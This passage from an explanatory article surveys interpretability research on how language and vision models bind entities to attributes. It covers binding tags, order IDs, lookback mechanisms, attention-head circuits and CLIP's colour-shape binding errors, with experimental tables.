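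The tag account also predicts that the vectors' positions hardly matter. LLaMA and Pythia models encode position by rotating the queries and keys within each attention step, rather than by adding a position encoding to the token vector. Researchers can therefore change a token's apparent position without changing its vector. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two people's names until they had swapped, then did the same with the countries. If the model paired words by position, its answers would have switched too.

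Moving the people made almost no difference. Moving the countries had a small effect, because a general bias toward recent words made countries that appeared later in the text more likely answers, whichever person the question was about. The pairings themselves did not change. The accuracy figures below correct for this bias by subtracting the median score for each place in the text.

### Exchanging the tags

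The simplest way to attach a tag is to add it. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the vectors for an attribute a and an entity e in pair number k are:

Attribute: Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)

Entity: Γ′(e, k) = f′(e) + b′(k)

Here f and f′ represent the content, and b and b′ are the tags. The tags for "Alice" and "France" can be different vectors as long as the model can match them, which the query and key matrices could do.

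The tags themselves are hard to isolate, but the difference between two tags is not. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the vectors for the second country over 500 texts and subtracted the average for the first country. The same countries can appear in either place, so the content cancels out and leaves b(2) − b(1). Adding this difference to "France" gives it the second tag:

f(France) + b(1) + [b(2) − b(1)] = f(France) + b(2)

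Subtracting it from "Thailand" gives that word the first tag. The text and the content of the vectors are unchanged, but the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The researchers then swapped the people's tags in the same way, both alone and together with the countries' tags. In the table, accuracy is the share of answers that are correct for the original text, first for questions about the first person and then about the second.

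| Tags exchanged | Alice | France | Bob | Thailand | Accuracy | Accuracy with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.99, 1.00 | |
| Countries | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.00, 0.03 | 0.98, 1.00 |
| People | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.98, 1.00 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97, 0.99 | 0.97, 1.00 |

Accuracy near zero means that the model consistently gave the other person's city. If the intervention had only damaged the vectors, the model would have guessed, with an accuracy of about 0.5. Exchanging both sets of tags restored the original answers, even though it changed the vectors more than exchanging one set. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, so the result depends on the direction of the change. These results are strong evidence that the model uses tags added to its vectors in this task.

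Valid tags seem to fill a continuous region of vector space rather than a fixed set of vectors. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between the two pairs' tags, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added new tags made from weighted sums of tag differences. The model could usually tell the pairs apart again if the new tags were far enough apart, but accuracy stayed near 50% if they were close together. The distance between two tags determines how well the model can distinguish them, as one would expect if attention compares tags by dot product, since closer tags produce more similar scores. Feng and Steinhardt later worked with Stuart Russell on probes that use this continuous region to read out which words a model has paired.

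### Tags from other tasks

If tags carry no content, tags from one task should work in another. Feng and Steinhardt tested this with three people and three countries, where guessing is right about 33% of the time. They erased the tags and replaced them with tag differences measured on other kinds of text.

| Source of the tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task | 88% |
| All the people named first, then all the countries | 87% |
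| People and the foods they like | 80% |
| Coloured shapes | 71% |
| People and one-sentence biographies | 47% |
| Nothing added | 30% |
| Random vectors | 31% |

In the coloured-shape texts, one shape might be red and another blue, and the model has to name the shape with a given colour. Tags from these texts worked fairly well for people and countries, which suggests that the model uses much the same tags in both kinds of text. The biographies did worst, but they differ most from the other tasks, because each attribute extends over many tokens.

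The tags also affect answers that require further reasoning. In a harder task for LLaMA-65B, the text gives the country whose capital each person lives in. The question adds facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asks which colour one of the people likes. The model was right 73% to 79% of the time. Exchanging one set of tags reduced this to 24% to 28%, and exchanging both sets brought it back to 71% to 77%.

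Swapping tags changed the answers more reliably in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt take this as a sign that the internal representations of larger models can be more structured, and so easier to interpret.

### When a model stores the pair directly

They also found a task in which a model does not use tags. The prompt lists two lettered options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and the model must give the letter of the one that fits a film review. LLaMA-30B could not do this when the options came before the review, so they used Tulu-13B, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

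The researchers ran the model on a second list with the letters swapped, "A: Negative" and "C: Positive". They copied only the vectors for the end of each line into the first run, such as those for "ative" and the space after it. The text there is the same in both lists, and "Negative" is the first option in both, so it should have the same tag. Under the tag account, the model's answers should not have changed, but they switched almost completely.

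The vectors at the end of each line must therefore contain the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding, in which attention copies one member of a pair into the vector for the other. A model could also use this method instead of tags in the capitals task. They do not establish why a model uses one method or the other, so evidence that a model uses tags in one task does not guarantee that it uses them in others.

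### A tag that counts

In the capitals texts, the first person always goes with the first country, so the experiments could not show whether a tag is an arbitrary label for a pair or a record of the pair's place in the sequence. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found evidence that the tag records the pair's place, and they call it an ordering ID.

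Dai and colleagues gave Llama2-7B texts that list seven objects and the box that holds each one. For example, Box Z holds the coffee, Box M the stone and Box H the map. The model then has to complete the sentence "Box Z contains the". They collected the model's vectors for the box's letter in this last sentence and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, most clearly in layer 8, the vectors were arranged along one direction in the order the text mentioned the boxes, whatever the boxes' letters or contents.

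They then moved the vector for "Z" along this direction in equal steps. The table gives the answers for one text.

| Steps added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object that many places after the coffee | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The answer moved through the list almost one object at a time. It repeated "map" and skipped "coat" because each place in the order covers a range of values along the direction, so a fixed step may fall short of the next range. Across 1,000 texts, the score for each object was highest at roughly the number of steps matching its place. Dai and colleagues got similar results with Llama3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

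The direction seems to record the order in which the boxes appear, rather than how many tokens into the text each one is. The researchers put filler such as "I will find out that" before the first box, which moves every box to a later position but keeps their order the same. The value along the direction was almost unrelated to the length of the filler and closely related to the order. They also inserted a string of "ah"s after the first pair. One step from the first box still produced the second object, whereas a step that represented a number of tokens would have landed among the "ah"s.

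This result is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's position experiment. They moved the vectors after the model had tagged them, and the tags stayed with the vectors. The order of the pairs can determine which tag each pair receives even if position has little effect on the later matching.

Dai and colleagues found that the direction encoded order almost as strongly in texts that mention objects and boxes without putting any object in a box, so it does not show that two things are related. The study also examined vectors in the question, not in the text before it, so it does not explain how the model assigns the numbers. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that in longer lists, order becomes an unreliable guide to the pairs in the middle.

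A single number is also not enough when each entity has several attributes. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts that give both the birthplace and the current home of several people. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the vectors for the cities formed a rough grid, with one direction for the person's number and another for the relation's number. Disturbing the vectors within this grid sharply reduced accuracy, while equivalent changes in random directions had little or no effect. Similar relations had similar values in the grid, so these tags depend partly on content.

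### The attention heads that pass on the order

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced the same kind of box task through the attention heads of Llama-7B. To find the heads that mattered for the task, they replaced the signal from one head to another with the signal from a text with different boxes and objects, then measured how much less likely the correct answer became. They found 72 such heads, in four groups.

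| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | earlier mention of the box | collect information from its part of the text |
| Position detectors | 20 | box label in the question | find the place of the matching object |
| Position transmitters | 7 | last word of the question | pass that place on |
| Value fetchers | 40 | last word of the question | attend to the object there and copy it |

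The researchers worked out what the middle groups pass on by patching their outputs between texts. In one example, the model reads that the document is in Box X, the pot in Box Y and the cross in Box Z, and is asked about Box X. The replacement outputs come from a text with different boxes and objects, where the question is about the third box. The model tended to answer "cross", the third object in its own text, rather than an object from the other text, so the heads had passed on a place in the order. Most of the position detectors and transmitters worked this way. The structure readers are named for what they attend to, because the tests did not show what they pass on.

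Prakash and colleagues could not define "place" exactly, but their follow-up tests suggest that the heads count object-box pairs. Adding another object and box at the start of the list disrupted the match more than adding general text before it, which made little difference. Changing "is in" to "is not in" also interfered, so the heads may depend on the relation as well as the order.

When Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the 72-head circuit with its average, the model still answered 66% of the questions correctly, as many as with all its heads intact. When they kept random sets of 72 heads instead, it answered almost none correctly. But heads outside the circuit can also help answer the questions. Without the value fetchers, the full model still answered 19% correctly, while the rest of the circuit alone answered none.

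Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised the full model's accuracy on the box task to 82%. The original 72 heads accounted for 88% to 89% of that performance in the fine-tuned models, which also used additional heads for the same functions. Arithmetic needs binding too, since a model must track which value belongs to which variable. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (Davies, Nadeau and colleagues, 2023) had already traced the copying of values in such problems to nine attention heads and one feedforward step.

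Feng and Steinhardt had only suggested that heads compare tags, and none of these results shows it directly. Oh and Demberg (2026) tested the idea in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, using texts in which two boxes exchange their contents. In Gemma and Llama models, changing the tag inside the relevant heads redirected attention to the object with the new tag and made that object a more likely answer. The tag was in both the queries and the keys in Gemma, but mainly in the keys in Llama.

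When the text said that the boxes had exchanged contents, the models seemed to keep the original tags and look up the other box's tag when the question came, rather than rewrite every pairing. In one Gemma model, 38 of 672 heads were enough to answer 89% of these questions correctly, compared with 34% for random sets of heads.

### Which training data produce tags

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to find out when symbolic mechanisms develop. In their main task, the network receives three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB and must complete a second example with the same pattern. The answer is "tree" after "dog cup dog, tree pen" and "pen" after "dog cup cup, tree pen".

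To test whether a network represented the rule separately from the words, they averaged its internal state at the third token for each rule. They then subtracted one rule's average and added the other's, much as Feng and Steinhardt had exchanged tags. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the network then gave the answer that fits the other rule.

Their second task tests binding. The network reads two name-attribute pairs and then a name, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and must answer "tall". The intervention swaps the network's average state for questions about the first pair with its average state for questions about the second, and a flip means the network gives the other person's attribute. Li and Webb tested the intervention on names they had not used to calculate the averages.

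| Training condition | Flip rate, pattern task | Flip rate, pairs task |
|---|---|---|
| Very small vocabulary | 0% (50 tokens) | 23% (5 tokens) |
| 100 tokens | 5% | near 100% |
| 500 tokens or more | near 100% | near 100% |
| Tokens in any role | 98% | 100% |
| Every token in one role only | near 0% | 44% |

The last two rows concern role bias. With full bias in the pattern task, half the tokens appear only as A during training and the other half only as B. In the pairs task, each token is always an entity or always an attribute. A network can then rely on what it has learned about particular tokens. In the pattern task, it still answered new examples of the same kind almost perfectly, but with a vocabulary of 100 it failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles. High accuracy on familiar data therefore doesn't show that a network has learned a general rule.

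More varied training also helped in other ways. In the pattern task, the flip rate rose from near zero with 200 training examples to 100% with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100, it rose from 5% to 95% when the network had to learn ten rules instead of two. Li and Webb took most of these measurements when a network first became accurate, and longer training could change the result. Networks with small vocabularies first learned a solution based on token statistics, and their flip rates rose sharply much later.

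The transformer's design mattered less. Using the same matrix for queries, keys and values left the flip rate in the pattern task at 100%, and replacing the dot product with a small network reduced it only to about 90%. A feedforward network without attention reached 100% in both tasks, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer to master the pattern task.

This feedforward network received the vectors for all the tokens side by side, so each word had its own place in the input and the network did not have to recover pairs from a sum. In the pairs task, the first attribute is also always the second token, so a network could compare the final name with the first one and then select the second or fourth token, without tagging any attribute. The intervention could flip that choice too. Feng and Steinhardt's test was stricter because they changed the tags on entities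 and attributes separately. Li and Webb acknowledge that how the feedforward network implements its solution is still an open question.

The effect of training data may extend to larger models. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that a text-only model retrieved bound information by relying on the positions of items, and that training on images shifted it towards matching the items themselves. Large pretrained models that handle images also relied more on matching than their text-only counterparts did.

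## From 2024: order, content and pointers in retrieving a bound attribute

An order tag lets a model match the second person with the second country. This works when a text contains two or three pairs, as most of Feng and Steinhardt's texts did. But they found that a model confuses two pairs whose tags are too close together, and a longer list puts more tags into the same space.

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger tested how distinct the tags remain. They trained probes to read a pair's place in the list from a model's vectors, using lists of 5 to 20 pairs. The probes easily identified the first and last pairs, but those in the middle overlapped, more so in longer lists. A model that relied on order alone would often retrieve an attribute from the wrong pair. The researchers found that models also use two other signals.

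### Four people and what they love

Take the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. Just before it retrieves the answer, the model could hold any of three things in its vector for the last token:

- The positional signal gives the place of the right pair, which is fourth.
- The lexical signal gives the word in the question, "Tim", and the model looks for whatever goes with it.
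- The reflexive signal points to the answer itself, the word "tea" in this text, which the model has located but not yet copied.

All three lead to "tea", so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. The researchers therefore wrote a second text in which the same words form different pairs.

| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
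| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

They ran the model on the second text, copied its vector for the last token, and put this vector into the run on the original text. Each signal now leads to a different answer. "Second pair" gives "jam", "Ann" gives "ale", and a pointer to "pie" gives "pie". If the vector has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

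The model could have answered "pie" because the copied vector held a pointer to that word or because it already held the word itself. To find out which, the researchers changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", which does not appear in the original. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the vector from the last layer before retrieval, but it did when they copied it from the next layer. The earlier vector therefore held a pointer, which does not work in a text that lacks the word it points to.

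### Why a model needs a reflexive signal

The lexical signal isn't enough because a mask stops each token from drawing on later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the model can copy "Tim" into the vector for "tea". To answer a question about Tim, it can then find "tea" by searching for a vector that contains "Tim". It can't answer "Who loves tea?" the same way, because "Tim" comes first and the vector for "Tim" can't contain "tea".

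The model can instead copy a pointer to "Tim" into the vector for "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model copies the pointer from the first "tea" to the second, and then to the last token, where it uses the pointer to find "Tim".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this route in a task about objects in boxes. They blocked the word in the question from attending to its earlier mention and to the token just after it. When the answer came first in its pair, accuracy fell to 6%. When the answer came last, the model still answered 90% correctly even with the question word blocked from attending to any object or box in the list. Unlike the reflexive signal, which has to come from the text, the lexical signal needs only the word in the question.

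### Twenty groups

The researchers tested nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, on two of their ten tasks. They tested two of these models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on all ten. In most tasks, each group has three members, as in "John performed rock music on the piano", and any of the three can be the answer.

With 20 groups, the positional signal determined nearly all the answers when it indicated the first or last group, but only about 20% when it indicated a group in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive signals determined many of the rest. Models relied mainly on the reflexive signal when the answer came first in its group, mainly on the lexical signal when the answer came last, and on both when it was in between.

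A list of 20 groups is longer than a list of three, and length alone might have weakened the positional signal. The researchers therefore added filler to the shorter lists to make every text equally long. The results stayed close to those without filler, so the weakening came mainly from the number of groups. This explains why order alone could account for a model's answers in earlier experiments with two or three pairs.

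### Adding the signals together

To measure how well the three signals explain a model's behaviour, the researchers used them to predict its scores for all the possible answers:

Score of group i = w × N(i; P, σ²) + (l if i = L) + (r if i = R)

P, L and R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate. N is a bell curve centred on P, so the positional signal also gives some support to nearby groups. The curve's width σ depends on P and is greatest towards the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive signals each support a single group. The weights w, l and r set the strength of each signal, and l and r can vary with the group.

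An example with invented weights shows why this combination works. Suppose the right answer is in the tenth of 20 groups, and the bell curve has a height of 2 and a σ of 2. After a softmax, the positional signal alone gives the right answer a probability of 17% and each neighbour 13%. If the lexical signal adds 4 to the tenth group, the right answer's probability rises to 92% and each neighbour's falls to about 1%.

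The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B on a task about musicians. For each of the 8,000 possible combinations of P, L and R in a list of 20, they averaged the model's answers over 150 interventions. They compared the formula's probabilities with the model's on combinations they had not used for fitting. In the table, 1 means the two sets of probabilities are identical and 0 means they do not overlap.

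| Signals in the formula | Answer first in group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, but position supports only one group | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, supporting one group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
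| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95, which the researchers describe as 95% agreement. This measures how similar the formula's probabilities are to the model's, not the share of answers the formula predicts correctly. An exact order tag alone does slightly worse than giving every group the same probability, because it assigns all the probability to one group and the model often chooses another.

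The formula leaves out some interactions. For instance, when the lexical and reflexive signals indicated nearby groups, the reflexive signal weakened the lexical one. The high scores show that such effects are small on average, at least in these tasks. In ordinary text, all three signals indicate the same group. When the researchers made just two agree, the model consistently gave the answer those two indicated.

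### How a lookback works

These experiments show what the last token's vector contains just before retrieval. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how such information gets there and how the model uses it. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, so each drink goes with both a character and a container. The model has to say what one of the characters believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character has not seen it filled.

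They found that the model repeatedly uses a procedure they call a lookback:

1. An early token holds a piece of reference information, such as an order tag.
2. The model copies this information into a later token's vector, where it serves as an address. The same vector also holds the payload, which is the information the model may need later.
3. When a question calls for the payload, the model copies the same reference information to the last token, where it serves as a pointer.
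4. The query computed from the pointer matches the key computed from the address, and attention copies the payload to the last token.

The model processes the story before the question appears. Storing addresses next to payloads lets it answer many possible questions without computing every answer in advance.

The model uses two lookbacks to find what Carla believes the cup contains. It first tags Bob, the bottle and the beer as the first character, container and drink, and Carla, the cup and the coffee as the second. It then copies Carla's tag and the cup's tag into the vector for "coffee".

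| | Address, in the vector for "coffee" | Pointer, at the last token | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding lookback | tags of Carla and the cup | tags of Carla and the cup, from the question | tag of the second drink |
| Answer lookback | tag of the second drink | tag of the second drink, from the binding lookback | the word "coffee" |

The payload of the first lookback becomes the pointer for the second. Pointers in this general sense can hold different kinds of information. Gur-Arieh and colleagues treat their positional, lexical and reflexive signals as three kinds of pointer.

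### Evidence for the two lookbacks

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Prakash and colleagues ran the model on two stories. The correct answer for the original story was "coffee". The second story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, and its correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When they copied the last token's vector from the second story's run into the original's, the model gave an answer that was wrong for both stories.

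When they copied the vector at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story, so the vector must have carried a drink's place rather than its name. When they copied it at layer 56 or later, the model answered "tea". The model had replaced the place with the drink itself somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

They also tested whether the address and the pointer come from the same source. They swapped the tags on the characters and containers, and the answer did not change, because the swap changed both the address and the pointer. They then repeated the swap while holding the drinks' vectors fixed, so the addresses stayed the same. The pointer now matched the other drink's address, and the model gave that drink as its answer.

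The model uses a third lookback when the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions. It should then answer "coffee" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains. The researchers took vectors from a story with this sentence and put them into a run on a story in which Bob could not see Carla. Up to layer 23, replacing the vectors for the sentence was enough to change the answer from "unknown". After layer 31, replacing the vectors for the question was enough. Between those layers, they had to replace both, which is what we would expect if an address in the sentence had to match a pointer in the question. They could not establish what this lookback retrieves, but they suggest that it is the observed character's tag.

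The researchers analysed only stories that the models answered correctly, and each had just two characters. The results show that order tags can serve as addresses and pointers, but they don't show how well lookbacks based on these tags would work in a longer story. The researchers found similar results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

### A grid of people and relations

A character's tag and a container's tag together identify one drink. Similarly, in the grid that Dai and colleagues reported in 2026, a person's number and a relation's number together identify one city. Two to five directions in the layer 15 vectors were enough to recover both numbers across five subject areas.

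To find out how models use the grid, the researchers gave them analogy questions. In one text, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The researchers paired Sean with Perm and asked what goes with Jose. The model has to infer the relation from the example and take the person from the name, and together these identify the cell that holds "Berlin".

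They moved a city's vector to 10,000 points across the plane of the grid and recorded the model's score for that city as the answer. The score was highest when the vector was in the cell for the city's own person and relation, and fell smoothly as it moved away. They also changed the numbers in the question. If the example is "Sean to Phoenix", the answer for Jose is "Austin", but adding one to the relation number of "Phoenix" should make "Berlin" more likely. These changes consistently lowered the original answer's score and raised the expected answer's.

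The relation numbers follow the order in which the text first introduces the relations, even when later sentences use a different order. To test whether the numbers instead count the facts about each person, the researchers shuffled the facts about the second and third people but left those about the first in their original order. A simple count would give "lives in" the number 1 wherever it came before "was born in". But a rule for reading the numbers, learned from unshuffled texts, still explained about 80% of the variation on the shuffled ones.

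The evidence that they also depend partly on meaning comes from texts with four facts about each person, in which the researchers varied which facts were alike. In one text, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student, so the first two facts are similar and so are the last two. In another, the first fact differs from the other three. The second fact should resemble the first in one text and the third in the other, although its position is the same in both. Its vector in the grid followed this change, which a purely order-based number would not do. This test only compared vectors, so it does not show that the model uses the similarity to answer questions.

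### Order and content in queries and keys

The dot product of a query and a key is a single number, so it doesn't show whether a pointer and an address matched in order, in content or in something else. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, developed a way to separate these contributions. For each feature, they compute:

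ΔC = average of q ⊗ k when the feature matches − average of q ⊗ k when it does not

Here q ⊗ k is the grid of products from the earlier section on tensor products, with a query q and a key k in place of a filler and a role. If only the feature changes, other influences cancel out, and the main directions left in ΔC are those through which the feature affects the attention score.

They applied this to texts that list nine objects and the box that holds each one. For order, they compared the box listed in the same position as the object in the question with boxes in other positions. For content, they kept the position fixed and changed the object, for example from jam to a pen. In nine attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, order usually took up two or three directions and content nine or ten.

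They then swapped these parts of the keys between the correct box and another box. Swapping either order or content moved some of the head's attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping the same number of random directions had almost no effect. A single head can therefore combine positional and lexical signals. Since the keys came from the box labels, each label's vector must also have contained information about the object, much like the direct binding that Feng and Steinhardt found with lettered options.

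The method also divides the score for each token into a part due to order, a part due to content, and a remainder. In one example, the order part gave some weight to one wrong box, and the content part gave some to another. Neither error was visible in the total. The remainder was sizeable, so order and content do not fully explain where these heads attend.

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, proved a limit on how an attention head can combine position and content. They call a head positional if each position keeps its score when the earlier words are reordered, and symbolic if each word keeps its score wherever it moves. A head can be fully positional and fully symbolic on the same text only if it gives all those words equal scores, and then it can't pick out any of them.

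The heads that use both order and content are consistent with this proof, because a head can be partly positional and partly symbolic. Even a head that matches order tags counts as symbolic under this definition, because an order tag is part of a word's vector and moves with it.

### When the facts change

Texts often change a fact after stating it. Oh and Demberg used a task in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the text then swaps the contents of R and S. They concluded that models keep the original tags and, when asked what a swapped box contains, look up the other box's tag.

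Part of their evidence is about timing. They replaced the vector for the full stop after the swap with one from a text with a different outcome. If the model had already updated all three boxes, this should have changed its answers about all three, but it changed only the answers about the box that the swap instruction referred to. Replacing the vector for the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect, whichever box the question was about.

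If heads find the object by comparing tags, changing the tag in only the query or only the keys should break the match, and changing it in both should restore it. In Gemma 2 9B, the pair that received the most attention switched in 47% of cases after a change to the query alone, 31% after a change to the keys alone, and 12% after a change to both, compared with 6% for random changes. In the Llama models, changing both did not cancel the effect, so the evidence that heads compare tags is much weaker there.

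Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied texts that describe objects being put into boxes, removed and moved between boxes. They trained probes on CodeLlama-13B's vector for the last token of the question. For objects mentioned in the text, the probes predicted whether each one was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. They predicted which box each object was in with less than 30% accuracy, compared with about 12% for guessing. The vector therefore represented the contents of the box in question much better than those of the other boxes.

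The model did not seem to work through the changes one at a time either. If it had, the box's earlier contents should have been easiest to read in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones, but the probes showed no such sequence. When the text puts a new object into a box, the model retrieves it using much the same order information as for the original objects.

When an object is removed, the model instead keeps the original pair and adds a tag that makes the object a less likely answer. The tag suppresses the object whichever box the question is about, so it should cause errors when an object has left one box but another of the same kind is still in a different box. Tang and colleagues used the mechanism to predict new kinds of failure, confirmed them in the model's answers, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag.

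### Confusions between neighbours

An error in order should look different because the positional signal spreads over nearby groups. This should lead a model to confuse the tenth person's drink with the ninth or eleventh person's more often than with the first person's. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern when they made the three signals disagree. Many of the answers in the middle of the list matched none of the three signals, and these answers became rarer with distance from the place that the positional signal indicated.

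The model also fell back on position when the researchers copied in a lexical or reflexive signal that referred to a word missing from the text. Its answers then spread around the right place in the list. By contrast, a misdirected lexical or reflexive signal leads to one particular group, however far away it is.

Long stretches of unrelated text may make models confuse neighbours more often. When the researchers put filler sentences between the groups, the balance of the signals barely changed at first. As they added more filler, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

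Most of this evidence comes from runs in which researchers altered the model's vectors, so it does not show how often unaltered models confuse neighbouring groups. Researchers could test that by counting an unaltered model's errors by their distance from the correct group. If there were 20 groups, the correct answer was in the tenth, and errors were spread evenly over the others, 2 in 19 errors, or about 11%, would land on an immediate neighbour. With the invented weights used earlier and no lexical or reflexive signal, 32% would.

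## From 2022: binding errors and object tags in image models

An image model has to group patches into objects as well as match colours to shapes. Binding errors were easy to see in OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which drew a red zebra and a blue giraffe when asked for a blue zebra and a red giraffe. *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022) notes that OpenAI's researchers had already discussed failures on prompts such as "a red cube on top of a blue cube". According to *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022), a property named in the prompt would probably appear somewhere in the picture, but not necessarily on the right object. Sometimes it appeared on several unrelated objects.

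OpenAI's researchers suspected that the fault lay in CLIP, an earlier model on which DALL·E 2 is partly based. CLIP has one encoder that turns an image into a single pooled vector and another that does the same for a caption. Training brings the vectors of matching images and captions closer together. DALL·E 2 often mixed up attributes when it reconstructed pictures from such vectors.

Later tests supported the suspicion. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) found that CLIP could recognise attributes in simple synthetic images but matched them to objects no better than chance. CLIP treats a caption much like a list of words, so "a red cube and a blue sphere" fits a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere about as well as it fits the correct picture. Binding is still a standard test for image generators. *FineGRAIN* (2025) has separate categories for colours, shapes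 and textures that end up on the wrong object.

### More shared features, more errors

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested four image generators and four vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The vision-language models were GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. These four did a version of Treisman and Gelade's search task that measured accuracy instead of time. They always detected a green circle among red circles, even with 50 of them. Detecting a green L among red Ls and green Ts was harder. They were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and accuracy fell substantially as the number of objects grew.

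Because more objects could make a display harder for many reasons, Campbell and colleagues also counted feature triplets, sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A red square, a red circle and a blue circle form a triplet, because two are red and two are circles. A viewer who mispairs these features may report a blue square. The researchers asked the models to list every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects, and counted the changes needed to correct each list. The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets and in scenes with more objects. The image generators also made more errors when the prompt described more triplets.

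This resembles Treisman and Schmidt's comparison of displays that did or did not contain the parts of a false target, but it is less specific because the error count includes mistakes of every kind. The results show that errors are more common where mispairing is possible, but some of those errors may not be mispairings.

Campbell and colleagues also found that the models counted accurately up to about five objects and much less accurately beyond that. The models did worst when all the objects had the same colour and shape, which the researchers attribute to interference between similar objects. But swapping features between identical objects changes nothing, so these mistakes can't be wrong pairings of colour and shape. They more likely come from a failure to tell the objects apart.

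In a final experiment, the models compared three pairs of coloured shapes, shown either in one image or split across three to reduce the opportunity for confusion. GPT-4v listed all the features correctly in 85% of the single-image problems and all of the three-image problems. Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors in either condition.

These were the leading models of 2024, so the results do not show how well current ones bind. Small open models have since achieved perfect scores on simple displays. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave models images of three objects in a row or column and asked questions such as what colour the object to the left of another was. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered every question about synthetic images and 88% of those about composite photographs.

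### Measuring the binding in a vector

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model failed to register a pairing or registered it and failed to use it. To separate these, Huang and colleagues define binding information as what a representation reveals about which objects are present:

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

O is the object code, a list of which objects are present and absent, and Z is the model's vector or set of vectors. H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects, in bits, before Z is known, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

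If our two scenes are equally likely, H(O) is one bit. A plain sum of features doesn't show which scene it came from, so it holds no binding information. If a probe reading the vector always gives the right scene a probability of 0.9, the remaining uncertainty is at most −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, and the vector holds at least 0.85 bits of binding information.

To estimate the remaining uncertainty for images with many objects, the researchers train probes to predict whether each possible object is present. Each probe receives the vector and the correct answers for the objects already considered. The penalty for each prediction is −log₂ of the probability the probe gave to the correct answer, and the researchers sum the average penalties across all the objects. This total can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so a weak probe makes a vector seem to hold less information than it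 does.

They therefore tried several kinds of probe on the earlier images of 18 coloured shapes. Uncertainty about the objects in the test images was 39.9 bits. Knowing which colours and shapes were present would remove 7.0 bits, and the last column of the table covers only the remaining 32.9.

| Vectors | Probe | Uncertainty left (bits) | Information about objects recovered | Beyond what features determine |
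|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | linear | 34.2 | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Class token | quadratic | 22.0 | 44.9% | 37.9% |
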